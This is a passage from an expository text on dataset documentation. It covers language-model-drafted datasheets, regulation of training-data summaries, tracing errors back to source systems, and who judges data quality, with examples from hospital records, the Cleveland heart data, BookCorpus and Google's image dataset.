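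*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models fill in a Croissant record from the paper that describes a dataset. The record has 30 fields, 10 for basic facts and 20 for responsible AI. A model drafted the answers for 102 papers, and 22 people checked them. The team then compared the answers from 24 systems with the corrected ones, using 88 of the papers for the final test.

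The best system, a single request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 out of 1. It did better on the basic fields (0.752) than on responsible AI (0.687). The scores include partial credit, so 0.709 doesn't mean that 71% of the answers were correct. Newer models may well do better. Four designs that used the same model but divided the job into several steps did worse, scoring between 0.566 and 0.652. They left 11% to 15% of the documented responsible AI fields empty, compared with 2.4% for the single request.

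Of the ratings that found fault with the first drafts, 43% were for incomplete answers, 19.5% for information in the wrong field and 9.7% for made-up content. Some fields are unclear even to people. For example, the checkers disagreed about who counts as a dataset's "publisher", which could be the website that hosts it, the conference or the authors' university.

The scores are approximate. A second language model graded the longer answers. On 200 harder examples, its grade matched the human consensus 71.5% of the time, and it was usually more lenient when it disagreed.

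In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 2,541 examples of models and datasets. For each, several language models wrote a reference card from the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page. The systems being tested then wrote a card from the paper alone, and all of them did worse on data cards than on model cards. Zhang and colleagues think this is because datasets are a secondary topic in papers, which leave out details such as privacy measures and maintenance plans.

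The best system, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.30 out of 5 for the quality of its data cards but omitted about 30% of the fields in the reference cards. On average, the systems' cards covered less than half of the reference fields in categories such as ethics and maintenance. The same Qwen model had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, so it may have done well partly because its cards matched its own earlier choices.

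Zhang and colleagues then gave the model all three sources instead of just the paper, which made almost no difference. They conclude that the model struggled to find information scattered through long documents. They recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

Neither test covers what happens after a dataset changes. A paper describes the dataset as its authors knew it when they wrote, so a model that reads the paper perfectly will give much the same description next year, even if the hospital has replaced every monitor. The age of the data may also be unclear, since fewer than a quarter of the papers in *CroissantMiner* give the dates of collection.

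### Whether automation defeats the purpose

Gebru and colleagues object to automatic datasheets partly because of accuracy. In the January 2020 text of *Datasheets for Datasets*, they also argue that writing the answers by hand gives curators a chance to change how they make and maintain the dataset. A curator who has to explain how patients gave their consent may realise that nobody asked for it, and can fix this before collecting more data. If a language model writes "consent information not available" instead, the statement is accurate but doesn't lead the curator to change how the data is collected.

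Heger and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that software recomputes the counts whenever the data changes and people spend their time explaining the reasons. *Croissant Baker* divides the work this way. It calculates the dataset's structure from the files and leaves the description of what the data means to a person, or to a language model whose answers a person reviews.

This reply is mostly right, but counts involve some judgement too. For example, somebody has to decide that a question mark in the Adult dataset means "unknown". Counting can also prompt reflection, as it did when Bandy and Vincent found the duplicated books in BookCorpus, but not if a program updates the figures overnight and nobody looks at them.

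A compromise in which a language model drafts the reasons and the curator approves them is less convincing, because reviewers tend to accept a reasonable draft. Arda and colleagues saw a hint of this when they had 10 papers checked again, starting from a different model's drafts. The ranking of the systems stayed the same, but the corrected answers still favoured whichever model had written the drafts. Those reviewers had the paper in front of them and were looking for mistakes, and a busy curator would probably check less carefully.

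Gebru and colleagues do allow for some software, because they expect curators to write datasheets only if the task fits into their existing work, which may require new tools. A tool could support reflection by linking the figures to the curator's explanations. If the share of missing blood pressure readings rose from 2% to 5%, for example, the tool could mark the explanation as out of date until someone had reread it. The tool would calculate the share, but the curator would still have to find the cause of the change, such as a new clinic.

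### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to set rules for updating documentation, but the rules apply to models and services rather than to datasets. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data before they release a system to the public. They must publish one again before each substantial modification, which includes retraining that materially changes the system's performance. The summary includes the data collection period and a notice if collection is ongoing. Developers may estimate the size of dynamic datasets.

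Like the Nutrition Label's badge for update frequency, the notice about ongoing collection doesn't describe how the new data differs from the old.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Under the Commission's guidance, a provider that continues training a released model on new data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary significantly.

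Both rules depend on what the developer does to the model. When LAION removed the links to suspected abuse images, neither rule would have required a company that had already trained on the old version to revise its summary unless it also changed or retrained its model. The rules also would not have required LAION, as the dataset's publisher, to tell anyone about the removal.

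## The assumption that the consumer cannot reach the source system

Up-to-date documentation can show a consumer that a hospital replaced its monitors, but it can't restore a reading that was lost as the data left the hospital. Somebody has to go back to the record system for that. Researchers who download a public dataset usually can't, and the documentation frameworks suit people in their position best. Many other consumers work for the organisation that collected the data and may be able to get the missing reading with a phone call.

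### Choosing, rejecting and compensating

Holland and colleagues designed the Nutrition Label partly to help people select the best dataset for their purpose. A reader who sees a problem on the label can pick another dataset or allow for the problem while building the model. *Datasheets for Datasets* has similar aims for consumers and includes a question about what they could do to reduce a dataset's risks. These responses all leave the dataset unchanged, so the next person to download it will have the same problem.

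Gebru and colleagues also hope that people without access to a dataset can use its datasheet to build a similar one. These readers have neither the released copy nor access to the source system. For example, a team in Lyon that can't get permission to use the Boston hospital's data could read how the Boston curators selected their patients and apply the same rules to its own hospital's records. The team could then correct errors in its own dataset but not in Boston's.

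Customers of an AI service are even further from the source. Arnold and colleagues describe a transcription service "with all complexity hidden from the user", so a customer who gets a bad transcript can't examine the recordings that trained the model. They also argue that users, regulators and people affected by a service must be able to audit the systems underneath it, but they don't explain how when a supplier has answered "Proprietary".

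None of these texts states that consumers can't reach the source system. The forms imply it mainly through what they leave out, but each form also has questions that suggest consumers can reach it.

### Questions that lead back

The earlier test of this assumption was whether a consumer who finds a heart rate of 900 could trace it. A complete datasheet would give that consumer several places to look, including a list of known errors, the preprocessing software and a link to the raw data. If the raw data has 90, the error arose during preprocessing. If it also has 900, the consumer can write to the curator, whose contact details are on the datasheet.

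Another question is whether other people can extend or contribute to the dataset. If they can, the curator explains whether anyone will check the contributions and how they will reach other consumers. A curator could use this answer to invite corrections, although the question seems to be more about additions.

However, "raw" data is only the data before the curator processed it. If the hospital's export had lost some readings, the raw copy would lack them too. The datasheet has no question about which table and column a value came from or the query that extracted it.

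The 2018 Label gives contact details for the data's source and the dataset's author, so a consumer could reach the hospital directly. Holland and colleagues also considered a comments section where consumers could write to the label's authors, but left it for a later version.

The Data Cards template by Pushkarna and colleagues is more helpful. It includes the original sources, how the maintainers handle errors and feedback, and separate contacts for the publisher and the dataset's owners. The curator also lists which fields the team collected and kept, and which it collected but left out. In the template's example, a team downloads photographs from a website, replaces their identification numbers and removes the data that cameras store in each file. A consumer who needs to know when a photograph was taken can see that this information may exist and ask for it.

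Some early users of these forms could also have reached the source system easily. Product teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM tried datasheets, and the datasheet's instructions cover distribution both inside and outside an organisation. The practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed were documenting data at their own company. Gebru and colleagues note that some of their questions matter less to teams building internal datasets, but they don't suggest any that might matter more.

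Google's image dataset for fairness research shows how contact between colleagues can help. Nearly 40% of its perceived-age labels were "unknown", and the company's internal reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable. They discussed it with the dataset's makers, who attributed the high figure to the size of the people in the pictures. About 30% of the boxes drawn around people covered less than 1% of the image, which often left too little detail to judge an age. The makers left the labels unchanged but added an analysis of box sizes to the card, which gave readers a reason for the unknown ages. The makers had no access to the dataset's consumers, so they could not easily have asked them whether the unknown labels caused problems.

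### A faulty hospital export

Suppose a hospital exports records of 50,000 admissions to train a model, and 4,000 of them have no blood pressure reading. The blanks all look the same in the file. A data scientist at the hospital looks up 40 of them in the record system and finds readings for 35. On some wards, nurses measure blood pressure by hand and type it into a form. The export query reads only the table that the automatic monitors fill, so it missed these readings.

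The data scientist corrects the query to read both tables and runs it again. This recovers 3,500 readings and reduces the share of missing values from 8% to 1%. The other 500 patients never had their blood pressure measured.

A consumer who has only the file must drop or estimate all 4,000. Dropping them removes most of the patients from the wards that measure by hand. Estimating keeps them but can introduce errors that are hard to notice. Suppose the average blood pressure is 125 among the 46,000 patients with readings and 140 among the 3,500 whose readings the export lost, because the wards that measure by hand treat older people. If the consumer fills every blank with 125, the values for those 3,500 patients will be 15 points too low on average. The overall average will still look almost right, because the true average for everyone who was measured is about 126. A better method could use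 each patient's age, but it would still only estimate readings that the hospital already has.

Suppose one of the recovered readings is 1,200 because a nurse typed an extra zero. A consumer who changes it to 120 in a downloaded file has fixed one model's training data, but the next export will contain 1,200 again. If the hospital corrects its own record, the right value reaches every later export and any doctor who opens the patient's notes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises organisations to fix problems at the source where possible and clean the extracted data where not.

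But the data scientist shouldn't edit the record alone, because an unusual value may be genuine. Someone with clinical knowledge has to confirm the change, and the system should keep the old value. The curator then needs to release the corrected data as a new version.

Nobody took the 500 missing readings, so no query can recover them, but the data scientist can find out why they weren't taken. If some patients died within minutes of arriving, their missing readings are information about how ill they were. If one clinic had a broken machine, the hospital can replace it and have fewer gaps next year.

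Correcting the export also creates work if the hospital already uses a model trained on the old one. That model learned from data in which a blank usually meant that the patient was on a ward that measured by hand. Once the query works, blanks become rare and mean something else, so the hospital needs to test the model again and perhaps retrain it. A consumer elsewhere who is still using the old file may not know about the correction.

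### What a file can't reveal: the Cleveland heart data

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) is a well-known collection of patient records that consumers can use without access to the source system. It includes data on 303 patients from the Cleveland Clinic. The full database has 76 attributes, but published experiments use only 14, such as age, resting blood pressure and the diagnosis.

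*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies six common measures of data quality to the 14-column table. Six of its 4,242 cells are empty, so it is 99.9% complete. Four should contain the number of major blood vessels visible in an X-ray test, and two should contain the result of a heart scan. A program can also confirm that the table has no duplicate rows and that every value present is within a plausible range.

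A consumer who has only an extract can't establish that its values are accurate. A recorded blood pressure of 130 is plausible, but it would be just as plausible if the clinic had measured 150. Somebody would have to compare the extract with the clinic's own records to find the error, and even those records would be wrong if a nurse had misread the dial. The book therefore reports accuracy as "not assessable". It does the same for consistency, because the consumer has no second account of the same facts to compare with the extract.

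*The Data Hospital* (Scheurer, Porzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for software that guides researchers through cleaning a dataset. If the evidence can't support a claim about some aspect of quality, the software should report that instead of a score. The paper presents a concept and a prototype, but doesn't test whether researchers make better decisions with the prototype.

The book's example then fills the six blanks with the most common value in each column. Four patients are now recorded as having no visible vessels and two as having a normal scan. Completeness rises to 100%, although nobody has learned anything about these patients. A later user could easily mistake the invented results for real ones, so the book also records the step that added them.

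Others seem to have handled the blanks differently. SCI2S's *Heart Disease (Cleveland) data set*, a copy from a research group in Granada, lists "297 (303)" records and no missing values, so somebody presumably removed the six incomplete patients. Both edited tables look more complete than the original. A consumer with access to the clinic might have found the six missing results in its files, or learned that the tests were never done.

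The meaning of some columns is uncertain. The UCI description of the smoking column begins "I believe this is 1 = yes". The diagnosis column runs from 0 to 4, but the detailed notes define only 0 and 1, according to how far the patient's arteries had narrowed. Most experiments avoid this problem by treating 1 to 4 as a single group. Anyone who wanted to predict the severity of the disease would have to ask the people who made the data how a 2 differs from a 3.

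The archive itself once needed a new copy from the source. In an undated note stored with the files, David Aha reports that the full Cleveland file was damaged after the loss of a computer, that his own copy also appeared to be corrupt, and that he would have to ask the donor for another. He thought the 14-column file was usable because it seemed to be in good shape, and anyone with only the file could conclude little more.

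### Documentation for consumers with access

A consumer who can reach the source needs directions to it. For the blood pressure column in the hospital example, these might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source fields | First reading after admission, from the monitor table or the nurses' form |
| Extraction query | The saved query, with the date of each run and the name of the person who ran it |
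| Owners | The nursing office for the readings, the data team for the query |
| Issue log | 3 March: 3,500 readings missing. Cause: query did not read the nurses' form. Fixed 10 March. Affects all earlier exports |

The query is useful because a written description may be too vague to reveal the mistake. "We extracted the first blood pressure after admission" would describe both the faulty query and the corrected one. Listing two owners also saves time, since the data team can repair the query but can't make a ward measure more patients.

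A datasheet also lists known errors, but this issue log adds the cause of each problem, the date of the fix and the exports affected. Without it, several teams could each spend a week tracing the same 3,500 blanks to the same query. Scheurer and colleagues want a similar history for every change to a dataset, with the evidence for the problem, the proposed remedy, the person who approved it and the dataset version affected. They also keep the raw data untouched so a researcher can repeat the changes on a fresh copy.

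Software can record much of a dataset's lineage, the path from a source through each processing step to the finished dataset. With OpenLineage, an open standard, each program reports which datasets it read and wrote every time it runs. The report can also include the source column for each new column. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses OpenLineage on the heart data, and the resulting diagram shows that the cleaned table came from the raw one through a step that filled in missing values.

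But such a record leaves out anything the program should have read but didn't. In the hospital example, it would correctly link the blood pressure column to the monitor table but omit the nurses' form. A nurse would be more likely than a program to notice the omission.

Teams can also agree in advance on a data contract, in which the team that supplies the data commits to certain columns, units and limits, and to giving notice before it changes them. The hospital's data team might promise that no more than 2% of blood pressures will be missing. A program could then block the faulty export, in which 8% were missing, before anyone trained a model on it. It would not block an export in which every value was present but a tenth were wrong.

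Arnold and colleagues similarly suggest that a FactSheet for an AI service could form the basis of a service level agreement between supplier and customer. Either arrangement depends on the supplier having a reason to keep its promise. Two teams in one hospital share a manager, but a stranger who downloads a free dataset has little to bargain with.

### Recording where each check took place

Health researchers have begun to design documentation that covers both kinds of consumer. *A Framework for Transparent Reporting of Data Quality Analysis* (Wassell, Butler-Henderson and Verspoor, 2026) divides the life of a health record into five phases. Three take place at the organisation that generates the data, such as a clinic, which creates the data, converts it into other formats and may reuse it for its own purposes. The other two take place at the organisation that receives the data, such as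 a disease registry, which converts and reuses it again. The framework labels every quality check with the organisation, the phase and who or what was responsible.

The responsible party may be a patient, clinician, engineer or researcher, but also a wearable device, the record system or the whole clinic. Wassell and colleagues include the clinic because its policies affect what people write down. For example, if only some diagnosis codes qualify for reimbursement, clinicians may choose one of those over a similar code that doesn't.

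Wassell and colleagues give the example of a report that 15% of diagnosis codes are missing. A consumer can't tell what to do from that figure alone. The labelled version adds that the clinic requires a diagnosis only for visits it can bill for, and that the receiving organisation's engineers converted 92% of the codes successfully. Wassell and colleagues don't calculate how much each cause contributed, but a rough estimate is possible. If 92% of the recorded codes survived the conversion and the rest became blanks, about 92.4% of visits must have started with a code for 85% to end up with one (0.85 ÷ 0.92). So about 7.6% of visits never had a code and 7.4% lost theirs in the conversion. The engineers could therefore recover about half of the missing codes by repairing their own software, without asking the clinic.

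The labels don't always identify the cause. In another example, a field is 94% complete when the clinic checks what clinicians entered and 87% complete when a researcher checks it later. Wassell and colleagues conclude that the difference is not the clinicians' fault. It could come from the conversion or from the researcher using stricter criteria, and someone would have to compare the two sets of records to find out which.

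Checks at different points can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a field is reliable. A clinic's policy may require staff to record which side of the body a patient injured, which makes the field look reliable. But a check of each clinician's records might show that some never fill it in and others always enter the same side. A researcher whose copy of the data doesn't identify the clinicians would struggle to discover this.

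Wassell and colleagues developed the framework with clinicians and technical specialists, using 57,570 injury records from occupational health clinics in Australia. They haven't tried it on other datasets, and they found that classifying some checks required subjective judgement. They also recommend labelling an unclear problem by its suspected origin, so some labels will be guesses. Such a label is still more useful to a consumer than a percentage alone, because it suggests whom to ask first.

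### Good reasons to close the route

For many datasets the assumption is correct, and the curator made it so on purpose. According to the UCI page, the heart patients' names and social security numbers "were recently removed", which implies that an earlier copy of the database contained them. Those details would have let a consumer, or anyone else, trace an odd value to a particular person. To protect patients' privacy, the MIMIC team also made tracing difficult by using random patient numbers and shifting dates.

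Removing identifiers can stop even the clinic from checking a value. The full Cleveland database has a column for a patient identification number, but the 14-column table that most researchers use does not. If a researcher reported an unlikely blood pressure in that table, the clinic would have no number to look up the patient with.

Curators can protect patients and still correct records by replacing each patient's real number with a random one and keeping the key that links the two. A consumer reports the random number and the suspicious value, somebody at the hospital checks the record, and the curator publishes any correction. The consumer never learns who the patient is. The MIMIC team's public repository for reporting problems already gives outsiders a way to prompt corrections. Checking reports against hospital records takes staff time, though, and a stolen key could reveal patients'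 identities.

Licences and trade secrets can also prevent consumers from reaching the source system. A photo agency might let a company publish labels for the agency's pictures but not give the public access to the archive. The January 2020 text of *Datasheets for Datasets* warns that a datasheet could accidentally reveal proprietary information. An extraction query is especially revealing because it contains the names of internal tables and may help an attacker. An organisation could keep the query in its internal documentation and omit it from the public version.

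Sometimes the curator can't reach the source either. Gebru and colleagues point out that many curators assemble their data from websites and have no way to ask the people in it for consent or demographic details. They mention a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, for which demographic information is available about the workforce as a whole but not about each employee. A curator can report the overall figures, and a consumer can use them to judge roughly whose writing the collection contains.

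## The assumption that the curator can judge quality alone

A curator at the hospital can check that every blood pressure in a dataset matches the nurse's original entry, but whether the data is good enough also depends on what someone wants to do with it. The documentation frameworks still leave most statements about quality to the dataset's maker, who usually writes them before the dataset has any users.

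### Fitness for use

In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) defined data quality as fitness for use by data consumers. They took the idea from research on manufactured goods, where the customer ultimately decides whether a product is good enough.

To find out what consumers cared about, they surveyed 137 people who used data at work or had done so before business school. These people named 179 attributes of good data. Another 355 people, all graduates of one university's business programme, rated the importance of 118 attributes. Wang and Strong combined related attributes and had a further group sort the results, which left 15 dimensions in four categories:

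| Category | Dimensions | A question about hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation | Does the recorded blood pressure match the real one? |
| Contextual | Relevance, timeliness, completeness, amount of data, added value | Are there enough elderly patients for this study? |
| Representational | Ease of understanding, interpretability, consistency, conciseness | Is the patient's weight in kilograms or pounds? |
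| Accessibility | Ease of access, security | Can the research team get the files? |

Wang and Strong expected completeness to belong with accuracy, as a property of the data itself, but of the 18 people who first sorted the dimensions, 12 put it with relevance and only four with accuracy. This makes sense for the faulty hospital export, in which 8% of patients had no blood pressure reading. The export is complete enough for counting admissions but not for studying high blood pressure.

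Managers at one investment firm thought their data was perfect because it was accurate, but the firm's data consumers disagreed. Some data reached them too late, they couldn't tell where it came from, and nothing showed whether a figure was in dollars, pounds or yen, or in thousands or millions. Wang and Strong admit that their evidence for the framework's usefulness is anecdotal, and their respondents were business people rather than machine learning engineers.

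Those respondents still rated accuracy as the most important attribute, so a curator who checks for errors does something nearly every consumer wants. But an accurate value can be unfit for a task. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of the EDSS, the most common scale for measuring disability in multiple sclerosis. Its designers based it on men in American military hospitals during the Second World War. A clinic could record every patient's score correctly, and a researcher studying women with the disease would still need to ask whether the scale measures their disability well.

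### Enough data for one question but not for another

Suppose a hospital releases 10,000 patient records for testing models, and one model gets 10% of them wrong. The model's true error rate could be a little higher or lower, because another 10,000 patients would give a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the error rate and n is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases the margin is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 9.4% and 10.6%. That is precise enough for a hospital that will accept any rate below 12%.

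The head of the geriatric ward wants to know whether the model also stays below 12% for patients over 80. The dataset has only 200 of them, and the model gets 20 wrong. That is again 10%, but the margin is now about 4 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 865 patients over 80. (Both calculations assume that the patients in the dataset are a random sample of those the hospital treats.)

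Every record in this dataset is correct, and the curator hasn't hidden anything. But a datasheet description of the dataset as "large enough to evaluate models" would be true for only one of the two readers. A table of patients by age would serve both, since each could quickly work out their own margin.

Arnold and colleagues want suppliers to break down each performance figure by groups that matter to the expected customers, such as age groups. This would help the geriatric ward if the supplier had expected it to be a customer.

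People who judge datasets professionally can also overlook the task a dataset is meant for. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* mentions anecdotes about conference reviewers who rejected papers because a dataset was small or covered few languages. It points out that a small dataset may be enough for a particular claim, and that even a large one may be too small for its proposed use.

### Who writes the document and who can challenge it

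The five frameworks give most of the work to the same side:

| Document | Who fills it in | What someone who doubts an answer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The dataset's creators | Write to the contact address, or contribute if the creators allow it |
| Nutrition Label | The label's author, with some help from software | Write to the author or the data's source, where the label lists them |
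| FactSheet | The supplier of the service | Test the service, if the supplier gives access |
| Data Card | The dataset's producers | Write to the owners; at Google, assigned reviewers also rated new cards |
| Healthsheet | The curator, or whoever extracted the data | Write to the curator |

A consumer who disagrees can usually complain, but the curator decides whether to change the document. Data Cards come closest to including a second opinion, because producers can add what consumers have found while using the data.

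None of the frameworks states that a curator can judge quality alone. *Datasheets for Datasets* admits that creators can't foresee every use and advises them to consult experts from other fields, such as anthropologists, who have experience collecting demographic information. It also expresses the hope that people described in the data and communities affected by models will read datasheets, but it gives these readers no part in writing them.

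A curator filling in a datasheet has to answer "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" without knowing who will use the dataset. This is especially difficult in health research because researchers often develop a model first and then look for a dataset to try it on, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues found.

Google's assigned reviewers partly solved this problem because they could notice when a card left something unexplained. They would have had more trouble deciding whether 200 elderly patients were too few, because the answer depends on how much uncertainty a real consumer can tolerate.

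### The "unknown" ages

The reviewers of Google's image dataset for fairness research ran into this difficulty. The dataset has 100,000 boxes drawn around people in 30,000 photographs. Annotators labelled each box with the person's apparent gender and age range, so that researchers could test whether vision software works equally well for different groups.

Such labels are sensitive, and internal reviewers examined the dataset against the company's AI principles. They looked at each subgroup, discussed which uses were acceptable and recommended that the team write a Data Card. The team had already finished the dataset and analysed it thoroughly, but the results were scattered across several documents, and collecting them into a card took a few days.

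The reviewers couldn't judge the card's figure of nearly 40% "unknown" ages, and Pushkarna and colleagues report that the discussion led to further questions about when an annotator should choose "unknown". The dataset's makers explained that high rates were fairly typical of this kind of dataset and pointed out that 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the image. In a photograph 1,000 pixels square, a standing person in a box of that size might be 200 pixels tall, with a head less than 30 pixels high.

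This explained well how the labels came about, but it didn't answer the reviewers' question. Other datasets may have the same weakness, so being typical doesn't show that this dataset is good enough. The small boxes also can't account for all of the nearly 40,000 unknown age labels, because there are only about 30,000 such boxes. The rest must have had some other cause, such as people facing away from the camera.

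Whether the gaps matter depends on the task. A developer who wants to know if a detector finds women as often as men can ignore the age labels. A developer building a detector for use in cars may need to know whether it misses children more often than adults. About 60,000 boxes have an age label, but most of them probably show people close to the camera. The detector could do equally well on children and adults in those boxes and still miss children more often at the far end of a street, where detecting them matters most.

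After the card's release, some readers said it was useful and looked for templates to write their own. Pushkarna and colleagues don't mention whether any of these readers needed the age labels.

### What outsiders found in BookCorpus

Sometimes a dataset's creators never document it properly, and somebody else has to. BookCorpus is a collection of free, self-published books from the website Smashwords. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made it to train a system that matches dialogue in films to passages in books. They described it in one short paragraph and six statistics, including a total of 11,038 books. Google later used it to train its language model BERT, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models.

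Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote the missing datasheet. The creators no longer offered the data publicly, so Bandy and Vincent got a copy through a security flaw in the creators' website and then reported the flaw. The copy's word and sentence counts exactly matched those the creators had published. But it had only 7,185 different books, of which 2,930 appeared more than once and six appeared five times. The files were sorted into folders by genre, and the same book could be in both "Romance" and "Young Adult", which probably explains most of the duplicates.

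Bandy and Vincent point out that the duplicates in BookCorpus may not have harmed the original project. They are a bigger problem for a language model, because about 35% of the files are repeats and the model would train on some books several times as often as others. Builders of later text collections have removed repeated passages. If the creators of BookCorpus had written a datasheet in 2015 and called the data adequate, that judgment might have been right for their own task but wrong for language modeling, the use that made the dataset famous.

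The outsiders also found that romance was overrepresented, at 26% of the collection compared with 16% of all the books they could list on Smashwords in 2021. The creators had reported including only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter and 98 were empty. A sentence forbidding anyone to redistribute the book appeared 111 times.

Some of these discoveries came from questions that Bandy and Vincent had added to the standard list. These included how the sample compared with the rest of the website and why the books' authors had written them. A team interested in matching sentences had little reason to consider the second question. One author told *The Guardian* that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

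Outsiders also have limits, and their datasheets need checking as much as a curator's. Bandy and Vincent had to answer "Unknown" when asked who collected the books, when, and whether the collectors kept the raw files. Bandy and Vincent also couldn't be certain that their copy was the one used to train BERT. They estimated that about 3,490 authors wrote the books, but they had multiplied by 7,815 instead of 7,185, and the correct figure is about 3,210.

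### Interviewing the experts

Both the Google reviewers and the BookCorpus researchers lacked information that other people knew. Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Data Therapist*, built a tool to draw out such knowledge. They designed it for people who make charts from other people's data, but anyone training a model has much the same problem.

An expert uploads a table, and a language model writes 30 questions about it. The expert sees ten questions at a time, half from the model and half from *Datasheets for Datasets*, and can answer or delete them. The expert can also attach notes to the whole table or to particular rows, columns and cells. The model writes five more questions after each new note.

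Shin and colleagues tested the tool with eight experts, two each from accounting, molecular biology, political science and computer security. One member of each pair used the tool for 45 minutes, and the other worked on the same dataset with a human interviewer. The experts later rated how informative their own notes and their partner's were, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Origin of the note | Number of notes | Average rating |
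|---|---|---|
| Interviewer group: unprompted | 44 | 3.47 |
| Interviewer group: prompted by the interviewer | 49 | 3.74 |
| Tool group: unprompted | 40 | 3.61 |
| Tool group: answer to the model's question | 47 | 3.11 |
| Tool group: answer to a datasheet question | 22 | 2.22 |

The tool group wrote more notes, but its answers to questions were less informative than its unprompted notes. The interviewer had the opposite effect. Participants often deleted the datasheet questions, which most of them thought had little to do with their goals.

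The scale may partly explain the low rating for the datasheet questions. A note scored 1 if ordinary people already knew the information and 5 if only a few specialists did, so obscure information scored higher. The name of the person who maintains a dataset isn't specialist knowledge, but a consumer who finds an error will want it. With only eight participants, differences between the experts could also explain some of the results.

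The human interviewer was better at noticing which columns a newcomer wouldn't understand, while the model tended to ask for broad insights. The model also checks whether each answer addresses the question, but an expert may be able to pass this check too easily. In the paper's example, the question is how the International Monetary Fund has affected Argentina's position in a dataset. The model rejects an answer about layoffs because it doesn't mention that position. The expert's revised answer repeats the question's wording and mentions austerity measures, but still doesn't explain whether Argentina moved up or down.

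The main weakness for judging fitness is that the model plays a reader who knows nothing about the subject, rather than one with a particular task. An expert could explain every column of the hospital's table without having to consider whether 200 patients over 80 are enough. A consumer could presumably describe the task to the model first, but Shin and colleagues didn't test this.

### Scores from outside

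Another remedy is to have someone independent grade the dataset. Arnold and colleagues describe how rating agencies grade company bonds from AAA for the safest down to C or D. One grade can serve most bond buyers because they mainly want to know whether the company will repay them, but dataset users want to know different things.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* proposes DataRubrics, a scheme that covers ten aspects of a dataset, including its sources, annotators, quality checks, languages and code. A person or a language model reads the paper about the dataset and assigns labels for each aspect, with reasons and references to the relevant passages. For example, a label might record whether people or a model wrote the annotations.

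In the trial on 100 NeurIPS papers, one expert labelled each paper and a second looked for mistakes. The team then rechecked 100 of these labels with a language model's help and found that 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from mistaking human annotations for a model's, and the language model made similar mistakes when it did the labelling. If experts can't reliably tell from a paper who annotated the data, they will struggle even more to judge whether the annotations are good.

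In the trial, accepted and rejected papers were also about equally likely to describe guidelines for collecting their data. The team took this to mean that the conference's policy reaches everyone who submits. It could just as well mean that having guidelines does little to distinguish good datasets from bad ones.

The scheme instructs scorers to rely strictly on the paper. Anyone who scored BookCorpus this way would have accepted the figure of 11,038 books. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* also argues for judging each dataset by its intended purpose, but a scorer who sees only the paper can use only the purpose its authors intended.

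Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, are more cautious about what a score means. Their scheme has 143 indicators of ethics and trustworthiness, each with a question such as "Does the document mention that data subjects provided consent?" The possible answers are "no", "not applicable", "yes" and "yes with evidence or justification". A document gets the stronger "yes" if, for example, it reproduces the message participants received. Somebody still has to read the message and decide whether people were free to refuse.

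Hutiri and colleagues examined the documents of 114 datasets that include human voices. They grouped indicators into categories and gave a dataset credit for a whole category if its document satisfied a single indicator. Consent has nine indicators, so this was a generous test. Even so, few documents covered consent or privacy, and those for scraped datasets almost never did. More than half got credit for ownership and licensing, but naming a licence was enough to get it.

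A consumer can still use such a scheme to narrow the choice. For example, a company that needs recordings from people who agreed to take part can skip every dataset whose documents never mention consent, then carefully read the documents for the remaining datasets.

### Asking annotators and the people in the data

The annotators of Google's photographs knew why they had chosen "unknown" for each box. If they could have picked "too small", "face hidden" or "can't decide" instead, the reviewers could have got most of their answer without a meeting. Recording reasons would have slowed the labeling of 100,000 boxes, so a team would want to try it on a small sample first.

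People described in the data can also correct a curator's guesses, for instance by giving their own age or gender. Hutiri and colleagues found that more than half of the crowdsourced voice datasets documented some form of participant control. This category includes letting people describe themselves, running a pilot and using participants' feedback to redesign the task. Scraped datasets, which included most of those with more than 1,000 hours of recordings, rarely documented any participant control.

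Dataset creators can sometimes contact the people whose work they scrape. Many of the authors in BookCorpus had put their email addresses in their books, so its creators could have written to some of them. The authors could have objected to having their work used or pointed out that their books were on sale elsewhere. But they couldn't have judged whether 7,185 books were enough to train a language model, which is a question for the people training it.

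Consultation also changes little if the curator can ignore the answers. Most designers of documentation tools don't mention involving such people, according to the review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, so there is little evidence about which methods work.

### What only the curator knows

Curators can reply that nobody else knows how they made the data, and they are largely right. Bandy and Vincent could count duplicated books, but they couldn't work out exactly how the creators had cleaned the text. Google's reviewers had to ask the makers why so many ages were unknown. Outsiders also can't check most values for accuracy without the source records. If a curator leaves out a group of patients before saving the first file, even a careful outsider may never discover that those patients existed.

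But this is a stronger reason to ask curators for facts than to accept their verdict on whether the data is good enough. The curator is the best judge of whether a dataset suits the task it was made for. BookCorpus's creators were in a better position than anyone to know whether it helped them match films to books, but they had no such advantage in judging whether it was suitable for training BERT.

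Curators don't always know why their data were recorded as they were. One expert whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed described many health datasets as by-products of care, with codes that staff entered to understand a patient rather than for research. A curator at the hospital can explain what a code means but may not know why a doctor chose it over a similar one.

Wang and Strong describe a more sensible division of work in a system that the US Navy was developing after the Gulf War. A pilot or planner would specify a task, such as planning a strike or assessing damage, and the location, age, resolution and type of target it required. The system would then look for matching images. The people who supplied the images only had to record these facts about each one, without deciding which images were good.

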